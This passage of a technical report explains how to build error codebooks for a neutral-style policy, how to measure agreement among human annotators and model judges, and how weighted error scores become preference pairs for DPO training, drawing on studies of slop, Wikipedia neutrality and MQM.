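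To check the method, the researchers wrote their own explanations of what had gone wrong in 297 outputs from 12 datasets. The strongest models explained about two-thirds of the problems correctly, according to another model that compared the explanations. The models' groupings matched the researchers' much less well. On the adjusted Rand index, where random grouping would score about 0 and identical groups score 1, GPT-4o scored 0.14 on the real outputs and 0.73 on artificial data made up of known problems in different words. GPT-4o can evidently group clear descriptions, but with real outputs it was working from its own mistaken explanations, and people can reasonably group real faults in more than one way.

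In the dataset closest to a style policy, models had to rewrite toxic sentences politely. GPT-4o did better there, correctly explaining 78% of problems and getting a grouping score of 0.36, though on only 36 outputs. Some of its category names would still need rewriting before annotators could use them. For example, it wrote "Inadequate Toxicity Mitigation" where a person had written "Sentence not detoxified".

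Models were worst at recognising unexpected problems. In one case, the output and the reference answer were each correct under a different reading of an ambiguous question, but the models reported only that the two didn't match. A model that sorts breaches of a style policy could similarly attribute a problem to the answer when the policy is unclear. The method also needs a reference answer, which rarely exists for a political question. It identifies only one problem per output, although a single sentence can contain three.

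*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure, ErrorMap, and the taxonomy it produced, ErrorAtlas, from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each wrong answer, a model works out what a correct answer needed, finds the first major error and gives it a short, free-form label. The model then sorts these labels into categories in batches, revising the categories as it goes, and assigns every error to one of them.

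ErrorAtlas has 17 categories, including missing required elements, computation errors, irrelevant content and inappropriate refusals. None of them is about neutrality or tone, because they come from model outputs on benchmarks of other skills, such as mathematics, medicine and coding. A developer with a style policy could run the same procedure on outputs that broke the policy, since the existing list would not be enough.

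The coverage and accuracy figures for ErrorAtlas are weaker evidence of its quality than they seem. The researchers report that it covers 95.2% of the errors, but a few very broad categories could cover nearly everything. They measured its reported 92% accuracy by showing another model an error with two labels, the assigned one and a random one from the taxonomy, and asking which fitted better. Guessing would be right half the time, and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. Annotators have trouble telling similar categories apart, such as editorialising and promotional wording, so a harder test would use the most similar label as the alternative.

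Some better evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions whose creators had analysed GPT-4o's errors by hand. ErrorMap produced a similar breakdown, but it had no equivalent of the creators' "other" category, which held 10% of the errors. A model may put errors into named categories where they don't fit, and those errors could be the most useful to a designer.

### How many categories, and how many labels

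Designers have to decide how finely to divide the defects. In the Saudi taxonomy, ambiguous framing covers anything misleading or unclear that isn't outright false, including the wrong level of formality and distorted emphasis. It accounted for 174 of the 466 errors (37.3%), while omission came second with 84. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is framing rather than fabrication, but that ranking depends partly on how broad the category is. If it were split into three equal categories, each would have 58 errors, fewer than omission. A developer also can't tell from the total whether to work on formality or emphasis. The researchers deliberately kept the category broad. They acknowledge that it relies heavily on the evaluator's judgement, and they have not yet measured whether different evaluators would apply it alike.

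When categories are narrow, annotators may agree that a phrase is bad but disagree about why. Three of the LAMP writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. The passages they marked overlapped with a score of 0.57, where 1 is a complete match, but the score fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match. For example, all three objected to a comparison of some numbers to "an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition.

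A sensible rule is to put two kinds of error in separate categories if they need different fixes. A vague attribution usually needs a named source, while an editorial comment usually needs to be deleted, so it helps a developer to know which error the text contains. Clichés and purple prose both tend to need plainer or fresher wording, so merging them would probably lose little.

Allowing several labels on the same words would also remove some disagreements. The riddle, for example, is both a cliché and unnecessary. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that more than one category can be correct, but their editing tool required writers to choose one. However, a phrase with two labels may count twice in the error total.

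If each output can have only one label, the designers need a rule for choosing it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, sorted models' wrong answers to Chinese university exam questions into five categories, with a fixed order of priority for answers that had several faults:

1. Gaps in subject knowledge
2. Misunderstanding of the question
3. Faulty reasoning
4. Factual inaccuracy
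5. Wrong format

Counting only the highest-ranked error in each answer makes the labelling consistent, but it also affects the results. An answer that shows a gap in knowledge and has the wrong format counts only as a gap in knowledge. The two highest-ranked categories were also the largest, with 47.7% and 39.8% of the errors. They may be the most common, but this method would have favoured them anyway. Measuring the size of that effect would require a record of how often errors occurred together.

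A style taxonomy with the same kind of rule would lose a lot of information. If annotators could give the sentence about the "reckless" dam project only one label, and editorialising came first in the priority order, its vague attribution and advocacy would not be counted. It is better to label each span separately and use a priority order only when a report needs one label per text. That report should also give the number of texts that had more than one label.

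Annotators also need an "other" category, with a box for describing the problem. Without it, they will force new defects into whichever category seems closest, and the designers won't learn that a category is missing. Someone should read these descriptions regularly and add a category when similar ones accumulate. Of the 7,049 errors that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked, only one went into "other" and 48 into "hard to analyze", which could mean that the taxonomy is complete or that some of its categories are too broad.

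Disagreements are another reason to revise a codebook. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles each disputed case. If experts repeatedly disagree about one standard, the company rewrites it, because its definition may be ambiguous or its scale may divide cases in the wrong place. When experts understand the rule in the same way and still disagree, the company asks a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it can't reach agreement. Goldfarb and colleagues recognise that a single final label hides this kind of disagreement and plan to record ambiguity in future.

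After any revision, annotators should relabel the texts they labelled under the old version. Otherwise a new category will seem to become more common only because nobody could use it before.

### A codebook entry for vague attribution

The entry below applies these decisions to one category. Like the rules Goldfarb and colleagues describe, it has a substitution test and examples that pass and fail. All the examples are invented.

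| Part of the entry | Instructions to the annotator |
|---|---|
| Label | Vague attribution, version 1. |
| Rule in the policy | A text credits disputed claims to the people who make them. |
| Definition | The text credits a claim to a source that the reader cannot identify from the sentence, the surrounding text, the references or the user's question. |
| What to mark | Mark only the words that credit the claim, such as "Critics argue" or "is widely regarded as". Leave the claim itself unmarked. Mark every occurrence. |
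| Test | Ask "Who?" Try to replace the source with a name or a precisely defined group, using only the text, its references and the user's question. If you can't, apply the label. |
| Exclusions | Do not apply the label if the text names the source nearby, or if a named publication vouches for an anonymous informant and the text cites its report. |
| Similar labels | If the text names a source that never made the claim, use "unsupported attribution". If the text gives an opinion and credits it to nobody, use "editorialising". |
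| More than one label | Allowed. In "Critics whine that the fee is too high", mark "Critics whine that" as vague attribution and "whine" as a loaded term. If a report needs one label for the sentence, use vague attribution and record the other as secondary. |
| Severity | Major if people dispute the claim or if it could damage someone's reputation. Otherwise minor. |
| Repair | Name the source if the claim is disputed. If the claim is settled, state it without attribution. If a disputed claim has no identifiable source, delete it. |
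| If unsure | Choose "unsure" and explain the difficulty in one sentence. A senior annotator will decide, and the codebook's editors will review this entry if the same difficulty recurs. |

| Example | Apply the label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Observers have praised the museum's new wing." There is no reference. | Yes, minor | The reader cannot find out who praised it. |
| "Observers have praised the new wing. The architect Tom Reeve called it generous, and Lena Ortiz of the *Harbour Gazette* called it calm." | No | The second sentence identifies the observers. |
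| "The mayor is widely regarded as dishonest." There is no reference. | Yes, major | The sentence damages the mayor's reputation without revealing who holds this view. |
| "Scholars consider the letter a forgery." The only reference is to an article by one historian. | Yes, major if other historians dispute it | The reader can identify one scholar, but the sentence claims several. The repair is to name the historian. |
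| "Doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer." There is no reference. | Yes, minor | The claim is settled, so the repair is to delete "Doctors agree that". A reference to a medical association's statement would make the label unnecessary. |
| "An official who asked not to be named told the *Harbour Gazette* that the talks had failed." The reference is to the newspaper's report. | No | The reader can trace the claim to a newspaper that vouches for it. |
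| The user asks what Reeve and Ortiz thought of the new wing, and the answer begins "Both critics admired it." | No | The user's question identifies the critics. |

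## How consistently do people and model judges apply the labels?

A codebook entry like the one for vague attribution works only if annotators who follow it give the same labels to the same texts. To test this, developers have two or more annotators label some of the same texts and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases where annotators agree, but it is misleading when a defect is rare.

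### Agreement on a rare defect

Suppose two annotators look for vague attribution in 1,000 sentences. Each flags 30 sentences, and 15 of these are the same. They agree on 970 sentences, or 97%, but 955 of those are sentences that neither flagged. Each annotator flags only half of the sentences that the other flags.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each annotator flagged 3% of the sentences at random, both would flag the same sentence 0.09% of the time and both would pass it 94.09% of the time, so they would agree on 94.18%. Kappa compares the agreement they achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

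κ = (0.97 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.48

If each annotator had flagged half of the sentences, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

When a defect is rare, kappa also depends on very few cases. If the annotators had flagged 18 of the same sentences instead of 15, kappa would have been 0.59. A developer therefore needs either a large sample or one chosen to contain more of the defect than usual, although kappa from the second kind of sample doesn't carry over to ordinary output.

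Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and can treat "minor" versus "major" as a smaller disagreement than "no error" versus "major".

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less sharply when a defect is rare. In the example, AC1 is 0.97. However, it would still be 0.94 if the two annotators had flagged no sentences in common, so a high AC1 is weak evidence that they can recognise a rare defect. Reporting how many of the flagged sentences both annotators flagged is more informative.

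### Agreement on spans

Annotators find it harder to agree on exact spans than on labels for whole texts, partly because they have more answers to choose from. A yes-or-no question about a text has two answers, while a ten-word sentence contains 55 possible spans.

In the sentence "Experts agree that the government must stop this reckless project," one annotator might mark "must stop" as advocacy-like language, while another marks "the government must stop this reckless project". They agree completely that the text contains the defect, but if only exact matches count, their agreement on the span is zero. If overlap counts, the score depends on which span is the reference, because the longer span covers all of the shorter one, which covers only two of the longer one's seven words.

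A codebook can reduce these differences by specifying which words to mark. For example, the entry for vague attribution tells annotators to leave the claim itself unmarked. Developers also need to decide how much the exact start and end of each marked passage matter. They have little effect on a count of errors, but a large effect if a program will delete the marked text.

### How three copy-editors labelled "slop"

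"Slop" is an informal name for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and natural language processing to define it, and condensed their answers into a taxonomy. Five professional copy-editors then used the taxonomy to label ten news articles and ten short answers. When they met to compare their labels, most of the disagreements were about terminology and method. For example, "fluency" could mean correct grammar or natural language, and the editors weren't sure whether to label every fault or only the most important ones.

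After clarifying these points, the researchers kept three of the editors for the main study, each with at least 15 years' experience. The news articles came from a collection of 150, some by journalists and others by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or o1-pro. The short answers came from models such as Mistral-7B and Gemma 2, which had responded to questions that people had typed into Bing. All three editors labelled the same 45 articles and 10 answers, with these results for the seven final categories:

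| Category | What it covers | Kappa | AC1 | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information | 0.17 | 0.55 | 49.1% |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the task | 0.17 | 0.24 | 69.1% |
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | 0.18 | 0.75 | 30.9% |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.15 | 0.73 | 32.7% |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.13 | 0.15 | 74.5% |
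| Coherence | Poor organisation that makes the text hard to follow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 50.9% |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy, overcomplicated or unsuitable language | 0.01 | 0.24 | 70.9% |

Kappa is below 0.2 for every category. Shaib and colleagues trust AC1 more because the editors used the categories at different rates, and they consider the four categories with an AC1 above 0.5 reliable. That judgment seems too generous, because AC1 falls steadily as prevalence rises, so a high value may mainly reflect how rarely the editors used a category.

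The editors also differed widely in how much they marked, which the averages don't show. One marked 12.6 spans per news article, and the other two marked 5.9 and 3.7. The two more lenient editors agreed moderately about factual errors, with a kappa of 0.51, but neither agreed with the strictest editor much beyond chance (0.01 and 0.02). The researchers attribute such differences to editing style. The guide told everyone to label the most significant problems rather than everything possible, but people can follow that instruction and still set different thresholds.

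The agreement figure for bias is a poor guide to how well annotators would agree on editorialising, because the bias category covers both a claim that a policy was "universally beneficial" and a film review that contains no opinions. An encyclopedia's style policy would forbid only the first. The tone category is also a mixture, covering stiff phrasing, jargon, wordiness and overconfidence, and splitting it up might have made it easier to apply.

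The copy-editors agreed more about where the problems were than about what to call them, as did the writers who edited the LAMP paragraphs. When the researchers ignored the categories and compared only the highlighted text, each pair of copy-editors scored between 0.64 and 0.80, where 1 is complete overlap. However, these scores are not corrected for chance, and any passage that neither editor marked counts as complete agreement.

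Before marking any spans, each editor also decided whether the text as a whole was slop. On average, they labeled 36% of the texts slop, but the kappas for the three pairs of editors were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, about what guessing would produce. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the low prevalence of slop, but 36% isn't low, and AC1 was also poor (0.07 to 0.21). People agree more easily on a whole text than on a span when both judgments concern one well-defined defect, but "slop" combines many defects, and each editor can weigh them differently.

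### Which categories predicted the verdict

Editors were more likely to call a text slop if it had more spans (correlation 0.63). All seven categories helped predict the verdict, and relevance was the strongest predictor, followed by density and tone. The significant categories were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias in news articles, but factuality and structure in short answers. Wordiness probably wastes less of the reader's time in a 55-word answer than in an 870-word article, which may be why density was significant only in the articles.

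The editors' priorities differed too. One editor's verdicts on the news texts depended on density, relevance, factuality and bias, while another's depended only on density. No category significantly predicted the strictest editor's verdicts. Some of the overall correlation may also come from the procedure. The written guide told editors to highlight problems in texts they had judged to be slop, though they could also mark minor problems in texts they had passed. An editor who had just judged a text to be slop therefore had a reason to look for faults in it.

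### How automatic methods compared with the editors

No automatic method reproduced the editors' verdicts well. The best of the simpler methods used only features of grammar and sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses were nested. Its AUROC was 0.68, which means it would correctly rank a text the editors had called slop against one they hadn't 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

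Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. These model judges called only 3–8% of the texts slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and their kappas with the editors were between −0.01 and 0.03. The low kappas are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem, because the editors barely agreed with one another and so gave the judges no shared standard to match. The difference in how often they used the label is better evidence that the judges were more lenient than the editors.

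GPT-5 also had to copy out the words that made a text slop, and it mostly chose different words from the editors. Its precision (the share of its marked characters that the editors had also marked) and recall (the share of the editors' marked characters that it found) both stayed below 0.2. Adding up to five examples to the prompt made little difference. A much smaller Qwen model did better after the researchers trained it for the task, with a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30, so training on labels may help more than adding examples to the prompt.

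GPT-5 became much stricter when the researchers asked it about one category at a time. It marked passages for bias in 91% of the news articles, compared with 14% for the editors, and found low density in every article, compared with 32% for the editors. A model that calls few texts bad when asked for a verdict may still find a fault in almost all of them when asked to look for one, so developers need to test a judge with the exact question they plan to use.

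### How older models applied Wikipedia's policy

Slop is only loosely related to neutrality. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could apply the neutral point of view policy itself. They first posted the study in 2024 and used models that are now old: ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

The models classified 300 passages from Wikipedia's revision history as biased or neutral. Half were versions that an editor later corrected for bias, and half were corrected versions. Average accuracy was 58%, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither adding the text of the policy to the prompt nor adding ten examples from the same topic made a significant difference.

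The models also made different mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, when only half were. Mistral-Medium called too many neutral, while GPT-4's errors were balanced between the two. A developer using these models to measure how common bias was would have got a very different answer from each.

All three did best when a passage contained an obviously subjective word such as "brilliant", but they sometimes relied too much on such words. One neutral passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 classed "hypocrite" as an opinion stated as fact, although the passage clearly attributed the word to the advertisement. An annotator using the tests for editorialising would not have labelled the passage.

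These scores don't show how well a 2026 model would do, because models have improved a lot. But even a judge who applied the policy perfectly would probably score below 100%, because an editor may fix one biased word and leave another, and the dataset still labels the result neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test experienced editors on the same passages, so there is no human score to compare with the 64%.

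### Different edits, but popular ones

In a second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. On average, it added or removed 13.9 words per passage, not counting common words such as "the", while the editors added or removed 3.8. The editors mostly removed words, but GPT-4 added more than it removed.

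In one passage, the editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many other changes. In another, the editor removed "noted" from a description of a photographer, and one of GPT-4's versions replaced it with a longer phrase that broke the policy just as badly. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, telling GPT-4 to make only necessary changes raised precision from 37% to 47% but lowered recall from 77% to 67%.

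The researchers then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 crowdworkers, without revealing which came from GPT-4 and which from an editor. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent about 61%. Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were similar when the researchers left out the fastest quarter of participants, and when they kept only those who answered every training question correctly.

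GPT-4's smoother prose may have made its rewrites seem more neutral than they were. Readers in experiments by Hosking and colleagues similarly mistook irrelevance for factual error. But GPT-4 sometimes did better than the editor. When a passage said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the editor strengthened the claim by changing this to "treats", while GPT-4's versions avoided endorsing it. GPT-4 would have scored poorly on matches with the editors' changes, even though readers preferred its rewrites to the editors'.

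### Rules that need little judgement

Many rules in a style policy are much easier to apply than NPOV. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for long texts, includes a task in which models write a news article in Associated Press (AP) style. Each model gets a topic, the style rules and a list of statements that break them, and must include a corrected version of every statement in the article. For example, "7 apples" becomes "seven apples".

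The rules fall into ten categories. Eight are largely mechanical: numbers, punctuation, dates and times, addresses, titles, media references, capitalisation and technical terms. Two annotators with the rules in front of them would hardly ever disagree about changing "July 3rd" to "July 3". The other two, clarity and consistency, require more judgement. One statement in the clarity category describes genetically modified trees "creating a surreal, dreamlike landscape that glows softly at night". There are many ways to simplify it, and annotators could reasonably disagree about which are simple enough.

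None of the 23 models, all from 2024 and 2025, scored above 32 out of 100. The score also depends on whether the article includes all the statements, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor style. Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the judge, scored highest. It beat DeepSeek-R1 by about one point, so a slight bias toward its own writing could have put it first.

The choice of judge mattered even though most of the rules were mechanical. Xiao and colleagues had six models judge Llama 3.1 8B, and its score on this task ranged from 10.4 to 28.9. On a biography task, where the judge only had to check whether the text included certain facts, its score ranged from 57.9 to 60.7. The paper doesn't give separate scores for each category of AP rule, so the two categories that need judgement may have caused much of the variation.

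Mechanical rules often don't need a model judge. A short program can find every date written like "July 3rd", and in another *LongWeave* task an existing program checks the formatting of Python code. No program that simple can detect editorialising. If a policy contains both kinds of rule, developers should report agreement for each category, because near-perfect agreement on dates can raise the average and hide disagreement about editorialising.

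### How the choice of judge changes an audit

Newer models also differ widely as judges of neutrality. In October 2025, Elon Musk's xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model and promoted as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The prompt's definition of neutrality was based on NPOV.

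| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 points |
| Grok-4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 points |

All four judges rated Wikipedia neutral more often than the other encyclopedia, including Grok-4, which was judging its own model family's work. But the amount of bias measured depended heavily on the judge. Claude rated most of Wikipedia's articles on these politicians as biased, while DeepSeek rated nearly nine in ten as neutral. The estimated gap between the encyclopedias was more than three times as large with Claude as with DeepSeek.

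All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. Their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40. Much of the disagreement was about how much favourable wording an article could contain before it stopped being neutral. Claude rated 55% of the articles as biased in the politician's favour, far more than the other judges.

Vlahos and colleagues also removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the definition, which was based on Wikipedia's policy, had not favoured Wikipedia. It also suggests that the judges were mostly applying a standard of neutrality they already had, which is a problem for developers who expect a definition in the prompt to determine a judge's ratings. The older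 models in *Seeing Like an AI* were similarly unaffected by the text of the policy. However, the prompts in both studies were much less detailed than a full codebook, and the 2026 models may already have been trained on Wikipedia's rules.

No human annotators rated the articles, so the audit cannot show whether Claude was too strict or DeepSeek too lenient. It is reassuring that the judges agreed about which encyclopedia was more neutral, but they could share a bias. For example, all of them probably learned from Wikipedia during training and may treat its style as the normal way to write about a politician.

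### What a disagreement can mean

A low agreement score doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. Suppose one annotator marks "Residents fear that the quarry will pollute the river" as vague attribution and another doesn't. The codebook may not explain whether "residents" is specific enough. Or the codebook may be clear, but one annotator missed a reference at the end of the paragraph that identifies the residents.

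If the definition is at fault, disagreements will usually cluster in one category, and annotators' explanations will show that they read the rule differently. The confusion over "fluency" in the slop study was this kind of problem, and discussion could resolve it. After rewriting the definition, the developer should measure agreement on new texts, since annotators may remember the cases they discussed.

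Inattentive annotators tend to make scattered mistakes in every category, including the easy ones. Developers can identify these annotators by mixing in sentences with obvious answers, or by repeating some sentences a few weeks later. Someone who applies the rule carefully but differently from everyone else will mostly repeat their earlier labels, while someone who is guessing won't.

Annotators can also understand a category the same way but differ in how serious a case must be before they label it. The strictest editor in the slop study may be an example. Claude and DeepSeek may differ in the same way, because models that disagreed about how many articles were neutral still agreed about which encyclopedia was more neutral. Borderline examples in the codebook can bring these thresholds closer together. A severity scale may also help, because a strict annotator can then mark as minor a problem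 that a lenient one would ignore.

Some disagreements remain because the annotators hold different views. One may consider "regime" an ordinary word for an unelected government, while another thinks it condemns the government, even if both have read the rule on loaded terms carefully and know how people use the word. More training could make them agree, but perhaps only by teaching one of them to give the other's answer. In the slop study, agreement was still low after experienced editors had discussed their labels in three rounds. Forum AI's experts agreed more on political neutrality, but they gave a single verdict with the help of a flowchart.

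When annotators' views really differ, the developer should keep each annotator's label as well as the final decision. If three of five annotators object to "regime", a record of the 3–2 split is more useful than a single label because it shows that the word is disputed.

High agreement can be misleading, since two annotators who both miss an error will agree that the text is fine. Developers should compare some of the labels with labels from someone who knows the subject and has checked the sources.

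## How are error labels turned into preference rankings?

An annotator or model judge labels each text with a list of defects, but developers usually train on preference pairs. To build these pairs, developers can convert each list into a number and compare the numbers. The choice of conversion can reverse a ranking, even when everyone agrees on the labels.

### From labels to pairs

The procedure is roughly as follows:

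1. Sample several outputs for each prompt, usually from the model that the developer wants to train.
2. Label the defects in every output, using the codebook.
3. Give each output an error score. Multiply the number of defects in each category by that category's weight, add up the results and divide by the length of the text.
4. Compare the outputs for each prompt two at a time. If their scores differ by at least a chosen margin, they form a preference pair, and the output with the lower score is the better one.
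5. Drop all other pairs as ties.

As a formula, the score is:

Error score = 100 × (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …) / L

Here n₁ is the number of defects in the first category, w₁ is that category's weight, and L is the number of words. Multiplying by 100 gives a score per 100 words.

The formula comes from MQM, the framework for labelling translation errors. *XToM* (2025), a benchmark that uses MQM to check its translations, multiplies each count by a severity multiplier as well as a weight for the type of error. *LQM* (2026) subtracts the errors per word from a perfect score of 100 and replaces any negative result with zero. Ranking works better without that last step, because two short texts full of serious errors would tie at zero even if one was much worse.

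A model judge can label the errors. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes two ways to apply MQM with a language model. The model either marks error spans, which are then used to calculate a score, or gives a score directly. Marking spans is more useful for a style policy because a person can check each marked span.

Four labelled outputs give six possible pairs, so annotators label four texts instead of making six comparisons. If every output for a prompt has the same defects, the outputs tie, and the prompt may produce no preference pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts direct preference optimization, a common training method, so that developers can keep ties instead of dropping them.

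### How weights and length decide the winner

Suppose output A has 200 words and three minor defects, all vague attributions, with a weight of 1 each. Output B has 400 words and one major defect, a call to action, with a weight of 5. A ranks first by lowest total weight (3 against 5), but B ranks first by lowest weight per 100 words (1.25 against 1.5). If a major defect had a weight of only 2, B would rank first on both measures.

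| Weight of a major defect | Total (A against B) | Winner on total | Per 100 words (A against B) | Winner per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 against 2 | B | 1.5 against 0.5 | B |
| 3 | 3 against 3 | Tie | 1.5 against 0.75 | B |
| 5 | 3 against 5 | A | 1.5 against 1.25 | B |
| 10 | 3 against 10 | A | 1.5 against 2.5 | A |

Translation evaluators have used several of these ratios. The European Parliament multiplies minor errors by 50 and major ones by 150. This ratio of three would give A and B the same total. *Preliminary Stage*, part of a guide to MQM, gives default multipliers of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and severe errors.

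*Experts, Errors, and Context* chose its error weights by experiment. It fixed the weight of minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and one that could tell systems apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights and found the most stable ranking with 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. But the reported correlation was only 0.27 for that set and about 0.05 for the other three, so none of them seems very stable.

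A weight that ranks translation systems well may still rank individual texts badly. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, evaluators needed about 950 ratings per system for English to German, and about 3,700 for Chinese to English, before the ranking was likely to closely match the ranking from the full data. A preference pair has only one text on each side, so one wrong label can reverse the preference. If the annotator wrongly marked one of A's three attributions as vague, A's true score is 1.0 per 100 words and A should have beaten B.

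The margin removes pairs as close as this one. With a margin of 0.5 points per 100 words, A and B would count as a tie. A developer can choose the margin by having two annotators label some of the same outputs and finding how large the score difference must be before both usually rank the same text first. It also helps if one person labels all the outputs for a prompt, since annotators can differ widely in how much they mark, as the copy-editors in the slop study did.

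Dividing the penalty by text length is fair for defects that can occur in any sentence, because a longer text has more opportunities for them, but it is less fair for defects of the whole text. Leaving out the main opposing view is about as serious in 400 words as in 200, yet the longer text would get half the penalty. The penalty for such defects should not depend on length. Dividing by length also lets a model improve its score by padding.

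A scoring scheme also needs a rule for repeated errors. If an article calls a government a "regime" eight times, the writer arguably made one bad choice, not eight. W3C's *MQM Terminology* lets scorers count repeated errors at a reduced rate if they have the same wording and type.

Developers can borrow the arithmetic of MQM, but they need their own definitions of severity. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) instructs annotators to mark an error as minor if style, grammar or word choice "could be better/more natural", and as major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read. Under those definitions, nearly every breach of a style policy would be minor, including an open call to vote for a party.

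### What the training uses from each pair

Many developers train on preference pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to the usual form of RLHF. It adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

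Loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The terms are as follows:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ is the better output and y⁻ is the worse one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write the text y in response to x. It is the product of the probabilities of all the successive words, or more exactly of the word fragments that models use.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually a fixed copy of the model from before this training.
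- The logarithm of π/π₀ is positive if training has made the text more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
- β controls how far the model may move from the reference. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to satisfy the loss.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the model's implied probability that y⁺ is the better text.
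- The minus sign and the outer logarithm make the loss large when that probability is low.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if the better text becomes twice as likely and the worse text half as likely.

The loss includes the reference model because Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective of ordinary RLHF, which looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference. For the best such model, the reward of a text equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels this term and leaves the expression inside σ.

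Rafailov and colleagues also show that each training step raises the probability of the better text and lowers that of the worse one, with a larger adjustment if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. When they left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

The loss doesn't include the error labels. If A ranks above B, training makes all of A more likely, including its three vague attributions, and all of B less likely, including its accurate sentences. The ranking also omits the size of the difference, so scores of 1 and 1.6 produce the same ranking as scores of 0 and 20.

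The model can still learn about an error category from many pairs together. If vague attribution is more common in the rejected texts than in the preferred ones, training will tend to discourage it. But if a defect is rare, or often appears in preferred texts because its weight is low, training may do little to correct it or may even make it more common. Developers should therefore count how often each defect appears in the preferred and rejected texts before training.

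### Priority rules and disqualifying defects

A developer can keep minor defects from adding up and outweighing a serious one by putting the categories in strict order instead of giving them numerical weights. The output with fewer defects in the first category wins, and the second category matters only if the first is tied. If advocacy-like language comes first, A beats B because only B contains a call to action, but B wins if vague attribution comes first.

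Under strict priority, one mistaken label in the first category can outweigh ten correct ones elsewhere, and if outputs often differ in that category, the other categories will decide few pairs. Strict priority works best when errors in the first category are rare and easy to recognise, such as a quotation that the named speaker never said.

Another option is to treat one defect, such as an invented source, as disqualifying. The developer would never rank an output with that defect as the better text in a pair, and would drop the pair if both outputs had it.

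MQM evaluators have come close to this by using very large weights. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a translation too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors gets 25 points, the same as five major errors. Annotators could mark at most five errors per segment, so no segment could score worse than a garbled one. The European Parliament's multiplier for a critical error is 1,500, ten times the multiplier for a major error.

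When scores are adjusted for length, a large weight may not be enough to rank a text with a serious error below one with minor errors. In a 1,000-word text, an invented source with a weight of 25 adds 2.5 penalty points per 100 words. If the text has no other errors, it ranks above a 100-word text with three minor errors, which scores 3. A developer who considers an invented source unacceptable should use an explicit rule instead of relying on the weight.

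### A separate reward for each category

Using a separate reward for each error category avoids combining the categories into one verdict per text. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, called Fine-Grained RLHF. Annotators mark error spans and their categories, and each category gets its own reward model. During training, each reward model scores the text one segment at a time, and the language model receives the score at the end of that segment. A defect can therefore lower the reward at the sentence where it occurs rather than for the whole answer.

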